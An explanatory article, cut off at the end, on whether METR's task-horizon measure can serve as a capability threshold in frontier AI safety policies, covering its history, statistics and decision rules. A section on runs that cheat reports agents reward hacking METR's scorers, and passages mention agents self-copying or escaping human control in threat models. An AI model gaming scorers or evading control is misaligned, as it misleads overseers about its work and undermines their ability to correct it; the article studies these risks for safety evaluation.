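# Task-horizon length as a general risk indicator in AI capability thresholds

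## Capability thresholds and task length

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) model, fixed in advance, at which extra safeguards or a halt are required. Companies that build the most advanced models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish safety policies that contain such thresholds and test their models against them. Most of these thresholds concern a single danger, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. A more general measure of AI ability, the time horizon, has drawn much attention since 2025. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI agent completes with a stated probability. An agent is a model that has tools and works through a job in many steps. Could this one number replace the separate thresholds, or usefully supplement them?

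### Risk, capability and compute

Regulators in older industries often limit harm directly. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call such a limit a risk threshold, because it states how likely and how severe a harm may be. Risk thresholds are the most principled kind of limit but the hardest to apply to AI, because AI developers have very little of the failure history that aviation regulators use, and their risk estimates rest largely on expert guesses.

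A compute threshold, at the other extreme, is based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties. Anyone with the training records can check the figure, and a developer can forecast it before training starts. But it is only an indirect measure of potential harm, since a small model may have a dangerous skill while a huge one has none.

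The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, found that capability thresholds are the most common type in the industry, as a compromise between what matters and what people can measure. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Forum, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

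Koessler and colleagues propose using compute thresholds to identify models that need closer scrutiny, capability thresholds to trigger safeguards, and risk thresholds to help developers set the capability thresholds. They say risk thresholds could play a larger role if risk estimates improve. They also warn that capability is only a proxy for risk, since the danger depends as well on how many people want to misuse a model, how competent those people are and how well society has prepared.

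### Why thresholds go harm by harm

Developers derive a capability threshold from a threat model, which describes how a harm would come about, including who would act, what steps they would take and what abilities they would have. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), analysts may start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work back to what an AI would have to contribute, or start from something a model can do and ask where it might lead. Either way, they end with a particular actor and task. Unskilled people trying to make a known chemical weapon need different help from experts trying to design a new biological weapon. Meta's example of a capability that matters, "PhD level proficiency in biology", makes sense only as part of a threat model involving biology.

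A domain-specific threshold covers only one kind of harm. Once a model crosses it, the developer must put stronger safeguards in place and then judge whether they are good enough to release the model.

The Forum's members all cover at least two of three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattack; and autonomous behaviour. The first two mainly involve misuse risk, the risk that people use an AI system to do harm. The third involves autonomy risk, the risk that an AI system does harm by acting without human direction, or speeds up AI development beyond control. A time horizon measures how well an agent does a job by itself, so it is more relevant to autonomy risk than to misuse risk, where a person may do most of the job.

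Thresholds written separately for each harm cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. Koessler and colleagues point out that developers who set capability thresholds this way may unintentionally be strict about one harm and lax about another. This is partly why they favour risk thresholds, which can use the same units, such as deaths or dollars, in every domain. Hours of human work are also a common unit, but they measure ability rather than risk, so using the same threshold in hours for biology and hacking would not by itself set the same level of risk for both.

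### What a time horizon measures

Suppose a competent freelance programmer would need four hours to write a program that flags duplicates in three years of a small firm's invoices. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours should succeed at jobs of that difficulty about half the time. Its 80% horizon is the task length at which it should succeed four times in five. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which would put this agent's 80% horizon between forty minutes and an hour.

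A four-hour horizon refers to the time a human programmer would need for a task. The most common error is to read it as four hours of independent work by the agent. METR, the research organisation where Kwa and colleagues did their work, rejects that reading with a plain "No" on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps, often writing code in one go and looking up fewer things. The agent might therefore deliver the invoice program within an hour. It might also run all night and deliver nothing, which would not give it an eight-hour horizon.

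A long task in METR's sense is one connected piece of work, such as debugging a complicated system where each repair exposes a new fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. The human in the comparison is someone new to the project, like a recent hire, rather than the person who built it. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average over quite different tasks. For example, GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

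An employer therefore cannot hand over every job shorter than the horizon to an AI. One of the lead researchers makes this point in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), explaining that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and that existing tests have far too few tasks to measure a horizon at 99%.

### Where the idea came from

The word "horizon" entered this debate with a different meaning. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was trying to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI able to transform the economy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, wrote the total as a product:

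training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

Here F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", roughly the stretch of activity that matches a second of human thought. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, that a model needs before its trainers can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. It is tiny for predicting the next word but could be years for learning to run a company. The last bracket is the number of such horizons the model must go through in training, which rises with its number of parameters, P. Cotra estimated the constants K and α from evidence on how training scales. She thought any value of H from one second to several years was plausible and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimates ran from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations depending on H, a ten-million-fold spread.

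Her horizon is a property of a training problem, not a score that a model gets. The present meaning comes from Richard Ngo, according to the history of the idea in the AI Futures Project's *Beyond the last horizon*. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) proposed to stop treating artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a line that a system either has or has not crossed. He called a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-second AGI recognises objects in pictures and answers trivia, a one-hour AGI sits exams and gives legal opinions, and a one-month AGI founds start-ups and makes scientific discoveries. Ngo ordered tasks by time because he thought it was very hard for an AI to stay coherent over time. The longer an AI works, the further it strays from anything in its training, and training on long tasks takes more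 compute and more calendar time.

A commenter on the post raised an objection that persists. He noted that summarising a 10,000-page book and doing original research on a new laser sensor could both take a person a month. He expected large language models to manage the summary soon but never the research, which he thought would need new algorithmic breakthroughs. Ngo conceded that AI would not become able to do all tasks of equal length at the same time, but predicted that the gaps would be smaller than one would otherwise expect.

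METR turned the idea into a measurement in March 2025. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on most of 170 tasks, mainly in software, that ranged from one second to thirty hours, and ran models released since 2019 on the same tasks. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the model has an even chance of success. This horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months. METR's measure covers software and research and requires only an even chance of success, whereas Ngo's definition covers most cognitive work and requires beating most experts, so a one-month horizon in METR's sense does not make a model a one-month AGI.

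On the paper's first page, the researchers note that developers had committed to tie their safeguards to measured capabilities. They also come close to setting a threshold. They extrapolated to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, partly because of Ngo's description of what a one-month system could do, and wrote that they could not rule out that such a system would have "the ability for catastrophic harm".

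### The case for one general number

Many of the harms people fear from AI would take a long time to carry out. Kwa and colleagues mention agents that develop weapons of mass destruction on their own, or copy themselves and adapt outside human control, and such projects involve many steps, mistakes and repairs. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which summarizes their paper, reports that agents seem to fail at such work more because they cannot string together long sequences of actions than because they lack the skill for any single step. The models of early 2025 succeeded almost always on tasks that take people under four minutes, and less than a tenth of the time on tasks that take people more than about four hours. If this inability to sustain long work is what limits agents in several threat models, a measure of it is relevant to all of them. The argument is weaker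 when a human attacker carries out the long project and wants only advice from the AI.

Time-horizon evaluations also take less work than evaluations built around specific threat models, which require workshops, expert surveys and tabletop exercises in each field, followed by tests designed for each threat. METR reports that a time-horizon evaluation takes about a thousand runs on an existing set of tasks and one to two weeks of calendar time, and it does not have to be repeated for each type of harm. Preparing the tasks offsets some of this saving. The original set required more than 800 human attempts and 2,529 hours of paid work, and better models need longer tasks, which are more expensive. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the revised version, increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

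The most distinctive advantage of task-horizon length is that it has followed a trend. Safeguards take time to build, and a developer who can see a threshold coming can start early. METR argues that the forecast is fairly robust to measurement errors, because a tenfold error is a little over three doublings, which at seven months each shifts the expected date by about two years. The seven-month figure is out of date, however. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, puts recent growth at about ten times a year, up from roughly three times before 2024. At that pace, a tenfold error shifts the date by about one year.

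### Replace, supplement or screen

People who want to use the time horizon in safety policy could mean any of three things, each of which requires different evidence.

The boldest use of task-horizon length would be to replace a developer's separate thresholds for biology, cyberattack and autonomy with a single one, so that safeguards are required once a model's horizon reaches a set number of hours. This works only if models that are dangerous in any domain have long horizons and all other models have short ones. A model with a short horizon but deep knowledge of virology would go unnoticed, while one that can complete long programming tasks but knows no virology would trigger the full set of precautions.

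A developer could instead keep the specific thresholds, add a general one, and apply safeguards when a model crosses any of them. The general threshold would guard against harms that no one has modelled yet. Its misses matter little, as long as the developer does not relax the specific thresholds because of it. Its false alarms matter more, because they impose safeguards on models that may not need them.

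The most modest use of task-horizon length is as a screening trigger. It is an inexpensive, general measurement, and a developer must test a model for specific dangers once its task horizon passes a set value. Passing that value does not determine which safeguards the model needs. Some companies already use general scores this way, and European law uses training compute as a similar filter. A false alarm leads only to some extra testing, so the developer can set the value low. The more serious error is missing a dangerous model that stays below the value, since nobody will go on to test it.

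### Four questions for each case

Any use of the task horizon as a risk indicator requires checking first whether a longer horizon goes with a greater ability to cause the harm in question. Defining the horizon at a 50% success rate complicates this. A review of the METR paper on a personal blog, also titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, points out that an agent bent on escape or conquest needs to succeed only once, not half the time. An attack that must go unnoticed at every step, however, needs a success rate much higher than 50% on each piece of work. The horizon at which a harm becomes likely could therefore be above or below the published figure, depending on the threat model.

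A model's time horizon does not always carry over from one kind of task to another. METR's tasks are mostly software, and METR reports fairly similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on vision. A threshold set in hours of software work would mean something very different for laboratory work.

Precision matters most when a model's time horizon is near a threshold. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A company with an eight-hour threshold could not have told from this estimate whether the model had crossed it. The choice of curve adds to the uncertainty. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up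 to 35%.

How much warning a time-horizon threshold gives depends on how fast horizons grow. An agent with a four-hour horizon is two doublings short of sixteen hours. If horizons double every seven months, that leaves fourteen months to prepare, but if they grow tenfold a year, it leaves only about seven. METR calls its measurements beyond sixteen hours unreliable because its current task suite has too few hard tasks to measure models past that point. A developer who set a threshold above sixteen hours would therefore have no dependable way to tell when a model crossed it.

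## METR's software suite and its margin of error

A developer that writes a number of hours into its safety policy depends on METR's method of estimating them. METR assembles tasks, times people on them, runs an AI agent on each task several times and fits a curve to the successes and failures. Each step introduces some error, and the errors are largest for the most capable models, the ones a threshold is meant to identify.

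### From tasks to a curve

The 170 tasks in the original suite, Time Horizon 1.0, came from three collections. Sixty-six were single steps that take a software developer between one and thirty seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 came from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people from one minute to thirty hours. The last seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, all rated at eight hours. One task of about an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, with only a few examples to show the rules. One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies on past data run thirty times faster. A program scores every result.

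To measure how long a task takes people, Kwa and colleagues timed skilled professionals and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, so a single slow worker has less influence than in an ordinary average. Only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no usable human time, so they estimated it themselves.

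The agent then attempts each task, about eight times in the original study and six times in METR's current procedure. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance, which for RE-Bench is the average score people reached after seven to nine hours of work.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

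Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes people time t, and the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. The fit for each agent finds h, the agent's 50% horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p = σ(0) = 1/2. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one-hour to two-hour tasks lowers the agent's odds by the same factor as going from four hours to eight.

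Many tasks belong to families of close variants, and a large family could dominate the fit. METR therefore weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its family, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three standalone tasks.

### The 80% horizon

The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so β(log h − log t) must equal log 4. With natural logarithms, solving for t gives:

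80% horizon = h × 4^(−1/β)

An agent with a 50% horizon of 240 minutes has an 80% horizon of 60 minutes if β is 1 and 40 minutes if β is 0.77. These values of β correspond to the fourfold and sixfold gaps that Kwa and colleagues found between the two horizons. A flatter curve with a β of 0.6 would lower the 80% horizon to 24 minutes, so two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ a good deal in what they do reliably. At 99% success, the formula gives a horizon of 2.4 minutes for a β of 1 and under 40 seconds for a β of 0.77.

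The curve also predicts success rates on tasks longer than the horizon. With a β of 1, this agent should complete a third of eight-hour tasks and a fifth of sixteen-hour ones, so an agent only halfway to an eight-hour threshold can already do a fair amount of eight-hour work. Three attempts at an eight-hour task would give it a 70% chance of at least one success if its runs were independent, but they are not. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that an agent's repeated runs at a task were unanimous, all successes or all failures, in 83% of cases. Independent runs drawn from the fitted curve would be unanimous only about 60% of the time. Retrying therefore helps an attacker less than the 70% figure implies, because the agent can nearly always do some eight-hour tasks and nearly never do others.

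### Why the trend is surer than the values

METR calculates a 95% confidence interval for each horizon by resampling its own data, a method known as the bootstrap. In each round, it draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within each chosen family, then runs within each chosen task. It fits the curve again to the resampled data and records the horizon. The spread of the horizons from 10,000 rounds gives the interval. The three levels matter because variants of one task tend to succeed or fail together, so resampling only individual runs would understate the uncertainty.

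Most of the resulting error is shared between models. If the suite contains four-hour tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long. If every horizon is 50% too long, each point on a logarithmic chart moves up by the same distance and the slope stays the same. Kwa and colleagues therefore trusted the slope more than any single horizon estimate. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval from 166 to 240 days, or about 19% either way.

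The bootstrap treats each task's human time as exactly known, although these times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, and the intervals around individual horizons widened by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because people who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis was one pseudonymous writer's forum post, with code written mostly by AI, but its main finding agrees with METR's view that the trend's slope is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates.

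Task-length estimates also depend on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues studied repairs to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A task that METR's method rates at eight hours might take someone who already knows the code roughly half an hour to an hour and a half. A policy that sets a threshold in hours should therefore specify whose completion times it uses.

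### From suite 1.0 to suite 1.1

For Time Horizon 1.1, the January 2026 revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total to 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source evaluation system built by the UK AI Security Institute, and found that the move accounted for a relatively small share of the changes in horizons.

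METR's suite 1.1 has 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of them, one fewer than in suite 1.0, and the human times for the other 26 are estimates. Across the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks rely on an expert's estimate. Estimates are therefore most common among the longest tasks, where the most capable models are tested.

When METR moved from suite 1.0 to suite 1.1, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, though the models themselves had not changed. METR notes that the new estimates generally fall inside the old confidence intervals, as GPT-5's does (68 to 281 minutes). But a company that compared only the single estimate with a three-hour threshold would have placed GPT-5 below it on suite 1.0 and above it on suite 1.1.

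The revision also made the slope steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. Only errors that affect all models alike leave the slope unchanged, and this revision shortened the horizons of older models while lengthening those of newer ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. ErnestScribbler raised a similar worry but could not test it without more data from METR. If the stronger professionals were assigned the harder tasks, the human times on those tasks would be too short, which would affect the newest models far more than the old ones.

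### Runs that cheat

Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR searches for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. METR also removed or changed some tasks for suite 1.1 because they were easy to hack.

How evaluators score cheating runs can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose an agent makes 60 runs at eight-hour tasks, of which it honestly completes 24, fails 24 and cheats on 12. Its success rate is 40% if evaluators count cheating as failure, 50% if they discard those runs and 60% if they count them as successes. With a β of 1, the fitted formula gives horizons of 5 hours 20 minutes, 8 hours and 12 hours respectively, so the same runs could place the agent below, at or above an eight-hour threshold.

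Scoring the cheating runs as failures assumes that the agent could not have done the task honestly, which may be untrue if it cheated because that was quicker. Discarding them assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. Accepting them credits the agent with work it never did. For a capability threshold, scoring them as failures also makes an agent that is good at getting around its scorer look less capable, although getting around safeguards is one of the risks a safety policy is meant to address. A developer could reduce the problem by reporting all three figures and deciding in advance which one the threshold uses.

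### At the suite ceiling

Confidence intervals are widest for the most capable models. The table shows four models from METR's January 2026 release of suite 1.1, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026. The last row comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra wrote it after the Opus 4.6 result led her to abandon a forecast she had made seven weeks earlier. She had joined METR in the meantime.

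| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 5.5 |

A horizon is well measured when the suite has many shorter tasks that the agent usually completes and many longer ones that it usually fails. Once a model succeeds at nearly everything, its failures come from a handful of very long tasks, and the point where the curve would cross 50% has to be extrapolated. Leaving two or three of those tasks out of a bootstrap round moves that point by days. The lower end of the interval moves less, because the model's many successes on shorter tasks constrain it. On suite 1.0, the upper end of the interval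 for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. Suite 1.1 narrowed that interval, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated.

Small statistical choices also have large effects in this range. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted numbers from becoming too extreme. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Cotra gave the twelve-hour figure for Opus 4.6 two days later, so if the full 20% applied to that model, the earlier figure was about fifteen hours. The January figures in the table predate the correction and may be somewhat too high.

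Anthropic's next model exceeded the range that METR's suite could measure. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours. That lower limit would be enough to show that a model had crossed an eight-hour threshold, but not whether it had crossed a forty-hour one.

In response, METR introduced a longer suite on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents it as evidence about how far public models could speed up AI research, and the full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did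 noticeably worse on the tasks that call for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, says that on tasks with checkable answers, recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a working week. Faisal puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days, which lies between the 89 and 131 days that METR had calculated on suite 1.1.

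Forty-hour tasks are hard to time. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so one task of this length would need about 160 hours of paid work, and sixteen would take about as many hours as all the human attempts behind the original suite. At this length, METR would find it hard to avoid relying heavily on experts' estimates of how long tasks take, and errors in those estimates produce proportional errors in the horizon. If the experts overestimate every task near the horizon by a factor of two, a reported horizon of 40 hours is really 20 hours.

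### Nonlinear difficulty

METR's formula assumes that a task gets harder for AI at a steady rate each time its human length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that bends where the data bend:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, α is the AI's ability, and f, which is the same for all the models, converts human time into difficulty for AI. The fuller version uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. In this version, each task also has its own difficulty, which can differ from what its length predicts.

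The fitted f rises steadily over most of the range but is nearly flat between two and thirty minutes, where tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI. A model therefore needs only a fairly small gain in ability to go from a three-minute to a thirty-minute horizon. Going from thirty minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase on METR's chart, takes a much larger gain.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curves against the straight line by holding back a fifth of the 79 task families at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and scoring its predictions on the families left out. The new curves scored better on all twelve measures, though much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new horizon fell outside METR's 95% interval. That matters little for a threshold of eight hours, where the straight line and the spline give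 nearly the same estimates.

The uncertainty beyond the available data matters more. Nguyen and Fithian point out that nothing guarantees a steady rise in difficulty beyond thirty hours. If difficulty levelled off between forty and 160 hours, for example, a small improvement could take a model across the whole range, and a developer that expected two doublings' worth of warning would get almost none. If difficulty rose steeply instead, models might stay below the threshold even as they kept improving. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting each task's fitted difficulty against its human time whenever someone extends a suite, because neither problem would be visible in the headline chart.

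They also plotted the models' abilities directly, without converting them into hours. Once rescaled to fit METR's chart, the points were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's number therefore seems to be a sound measure of general ability on these tasks, even where it is not strictly the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum essay from August 2026, makes a similar but broader criticism. It argues that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, because a small increase in score may reflect a large gain in ability or almost none. Even if that is right, a threshold can still work, since it only requires that models above the line be more capable than models below it. A forecast of when models will cross the line is harder to justify, because it assumes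 that a given increase in score represents the same gain in ability anywhere on the scale.

### What the curve leaves open about failure

A threat that takes weeks to carry out gives an agent many chances to fail, so it would be useful to know whether an agent that gets through the first day is more or less likely to fail on the second. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far, the hazard. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in 2025 that agents have a constant hazard, which would give each agent a half-life, like a radioactive substance. In 2026 he concluded instead that the hazard declines as a task goes on, because fits to the data showed success rates falling more slowly at long task lengths than a half-life would predict. If so, an agent that gets through the opening stage of a long attack should be expected to keep going.

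Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve cannot support this conclusion, because the curve averages over different tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with an agent half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of thirty minutes. The hazard is constant within every task. The agent's average success rate is 58% on one-hour tasks, 25% on eight-hour tasks and 23% on nine-hour tasks. Success therefore drops by 42% as task length increases from zero to one hour, but by only about 8% from eight hours to nine. The agent appears to grow steadier as it works, but the decline slows because nearly all successes on the longer tasks come from the easy kind, where the hazard is lower.

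Zhao shows that this confusion is general. He describes the hazard within a task by a number k, which is below 1 if the hazard falls, 1 if it is constant and above 1 if it rises. In his model, a horizon curve with steepness β is consistent with any k of at least β. If β is below 1, a falling, constant or rising hazard could all have produced the same curve, and collecting more tasks would not distinguish them. Readers can check β from the two published horizons, since it is at most 1 whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less. The four- to sixfold gaps that Kwa and colleagues found meet this condition.

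Repeated runs of the same task contain the missing information. If the agent always solves some tasks and never solves others, the chance that two runs at a task both succeed equals the chance that a single run succeeds. If all tasks of a given length are equally hard for it, the chance is the square of the single-run rate. In Zhao's model, the gap between the one-run and two-run curves gives k. Applied to METR's public data, the method gave no evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For all five of the most capable models in suite 1.0, it pointed to a rising hazard, meaning that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on. The results for suite 1.1 were less consistent. When Zhao used only the tasks with measured human times, none of the ten most capable models clearly showed a rising hazard.

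These empirical results depend on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, including that a four-hour task behaves like the first four hours of a longer one. Zhao notes that the results could instead mean that task difficulty grows faster than the time tasks take humans. Settling this would require testing agents on the same task cut to several lengths. The negative result is more secure than the empirical ones, since it relies on classical theorems in survival analysis. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao used AI assistants for much of the mathematics but reports checking the proofs himself.

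A related problem is that a threshold set at 80% reliability is more sensitive to the choice of statistical model than one set at 50%, though it may look more cautious. Zhao cites work by Jonas Moss, who allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty and then separated an agent's success on a typical task from its average success across all tasks of that length. The 80% horizon differs by about a factor of ten between these two measures.

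### Deciding with an eight-hour threshold

Suppose a company's policy requires stronger safeguards once a model's 50% horizon reaches eight hours (480 minutes), and the company measures Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The estimate is well below the threshold, but the interval extends past it. How likely is it that the model has already crossed the threshold?

One simple way to estimate the chance that the true horizon exceeds the threshold is to treat the horizon as log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The natural logarithms of the interval's bounds, 170 and 729, differ by 1.456. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.371. The logarithms of the estimate, 320, and the threshold, 480, differ by 0.405, so the threshold is 1.09 standard deviations above the estimate. About 14% of the bell curve lies above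 that point.

That figure is rough. A confidence interval strictly describes how often the method captures the true value, so reading it as a spread of probabilities is slightly inaccurate. The interval is also lopsided, even on a logarithmic scale. Centring the bell curve on the middle of the interval, at 352 minutes, raises the chance to one in five. Widening the interval by the 14% that ErnestScribbler found gives one in six. If the March correction took the full 20% off this model's horizon, the estimate falls to 256 minutes and the chance to about one in twenty-two. Counting the failed human attempts raises the estimate, possibly to between 6 hours 50 minutes and 7 hours 50 minutes, just short of the threshold.

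The developer needs a decision rule before it sees the result, or it will be tempted to choose whichever interpretation lets it release the model. The simplest rule compares the point estimate with the threshold. It is easy to explain and treats errors in both directions alike, so a model exactly at the threshold has about an even chance of passing as safe. It also gives the developer no reason to measure more precisely, because an imprecise estimate counts as much as a precise one.

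A stricter rule is triggered when the upper end of the interval reaches eight hours. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can avoid a false alarm by paying for more long tasks to narrow the interval. A rule that required the lower end to pass eight hours would not have been triggered even by Opus 4.6, whose lower end was 5.3 hours.

The company can instead keep the point estimate but add a safety margin by acting at a lower value. With the uncertainty measured for Opus 4.5, it would have to act at an estimate of about 4 hours 20 minutes to keep the chance of missing a crossing below 5%. Models also improve between tests. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the company tests every three months, allowing for that growth lowers the trigger to about two and a half hours. The table applies the rules to three models, using the trigger of 4 hours 20 minutes.

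| Rule | GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate reaches 8 h | No | No | Yes |
| Upper end reaches 8 h | Yes, exactly | Yes | Yes |
| Estimate reaches 4 h 20 min | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lower end reaches 8 h | No | No | No |

The entry for GPT-5 under the upper-end rule depends on which version of the suite METR used. When METR first tested the model in August 2025, on suite 1.0, the upper end was under five hours, so the rule would not have required the company to act. Based on the figures available at the time, the rule would first have required action for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, two months before the point-estimate rule would have required it for Opus 4.6.

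The best rule depends on how bad each mistake would be. With a one-in-seven chance that Opus 4.5 is over the threshold, applying the safeguards is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model would be more than about six times as bad as protecting a harmless one. If crossing the threshold only obliges the company to run more tests, a false alarm wastes a few weeks of work and the upper-end rule is an easy choice. If crossing it means halting a release, the company will want firmer evidence or choose a higher threshold.

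A higher threshold, however, can exceed what the suite can measure. On suite 1.1, a company with a 40-hour threshold would have had to act on Opus 4.6 under the upper-end rule, because the interval extended to 66 hours, even though the best estimate was 12. Under the point-estimate rule, it would have had no usable result for Mythos Preview. A policy with a threshold that high has to state in advance whether a result of "at least 16 hours" counts as crossing it, since more runs on the same tasks would not settle the question.

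## Time horizons on other kinds of work

Anyone who sets an eight-hour threshold is assuming that eight hours of human effort means much the same thing in every kind of work. The forum essay *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* argues that ordinary benchmarks are little use for forecasting because nobody has yet built the tests that will challenge later models. METR got around this by putting scores from different tests on one scale, the time people need to do the tasks. A threshold in hours could cover many kinds of work if that scale holds outside software, but otherwise it covers only the tasks on METR's list.

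### Nine other benchmarks

In July 2025, METR applied its time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks, on work ranging from mathematics to operating a computer by looking at its screen. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons in visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. An agent with an eight-hour software horizon would therefore have a horizon of only five to twelve minutes on that work. METR attributes this gap to weaknesses such as poor perception. An agent that misreads a menu can fail a one-minute task, however well it plans. Physical work is harder still for these models. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee.

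A regulator could not correct for this by dividing software hours by a constant, because better image recognition might lengthen the visual horizon many times over in one model generation without changing the software horizon.

Growth rates also differed by benchmark, with doubling times ranging from 2.5 to 17 months. An agent's horizon would grow from two hours to eight in five months at the fastest rate, but would take almost three years at the slowest. If two skills had equal horizons today, one horizon could be 17 times as long as the other in a year. A developer that planned its safeguards around the software trend might therefore introduce them far too early for one danger and far too late for another.

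### Tasks whose length predicts nothing

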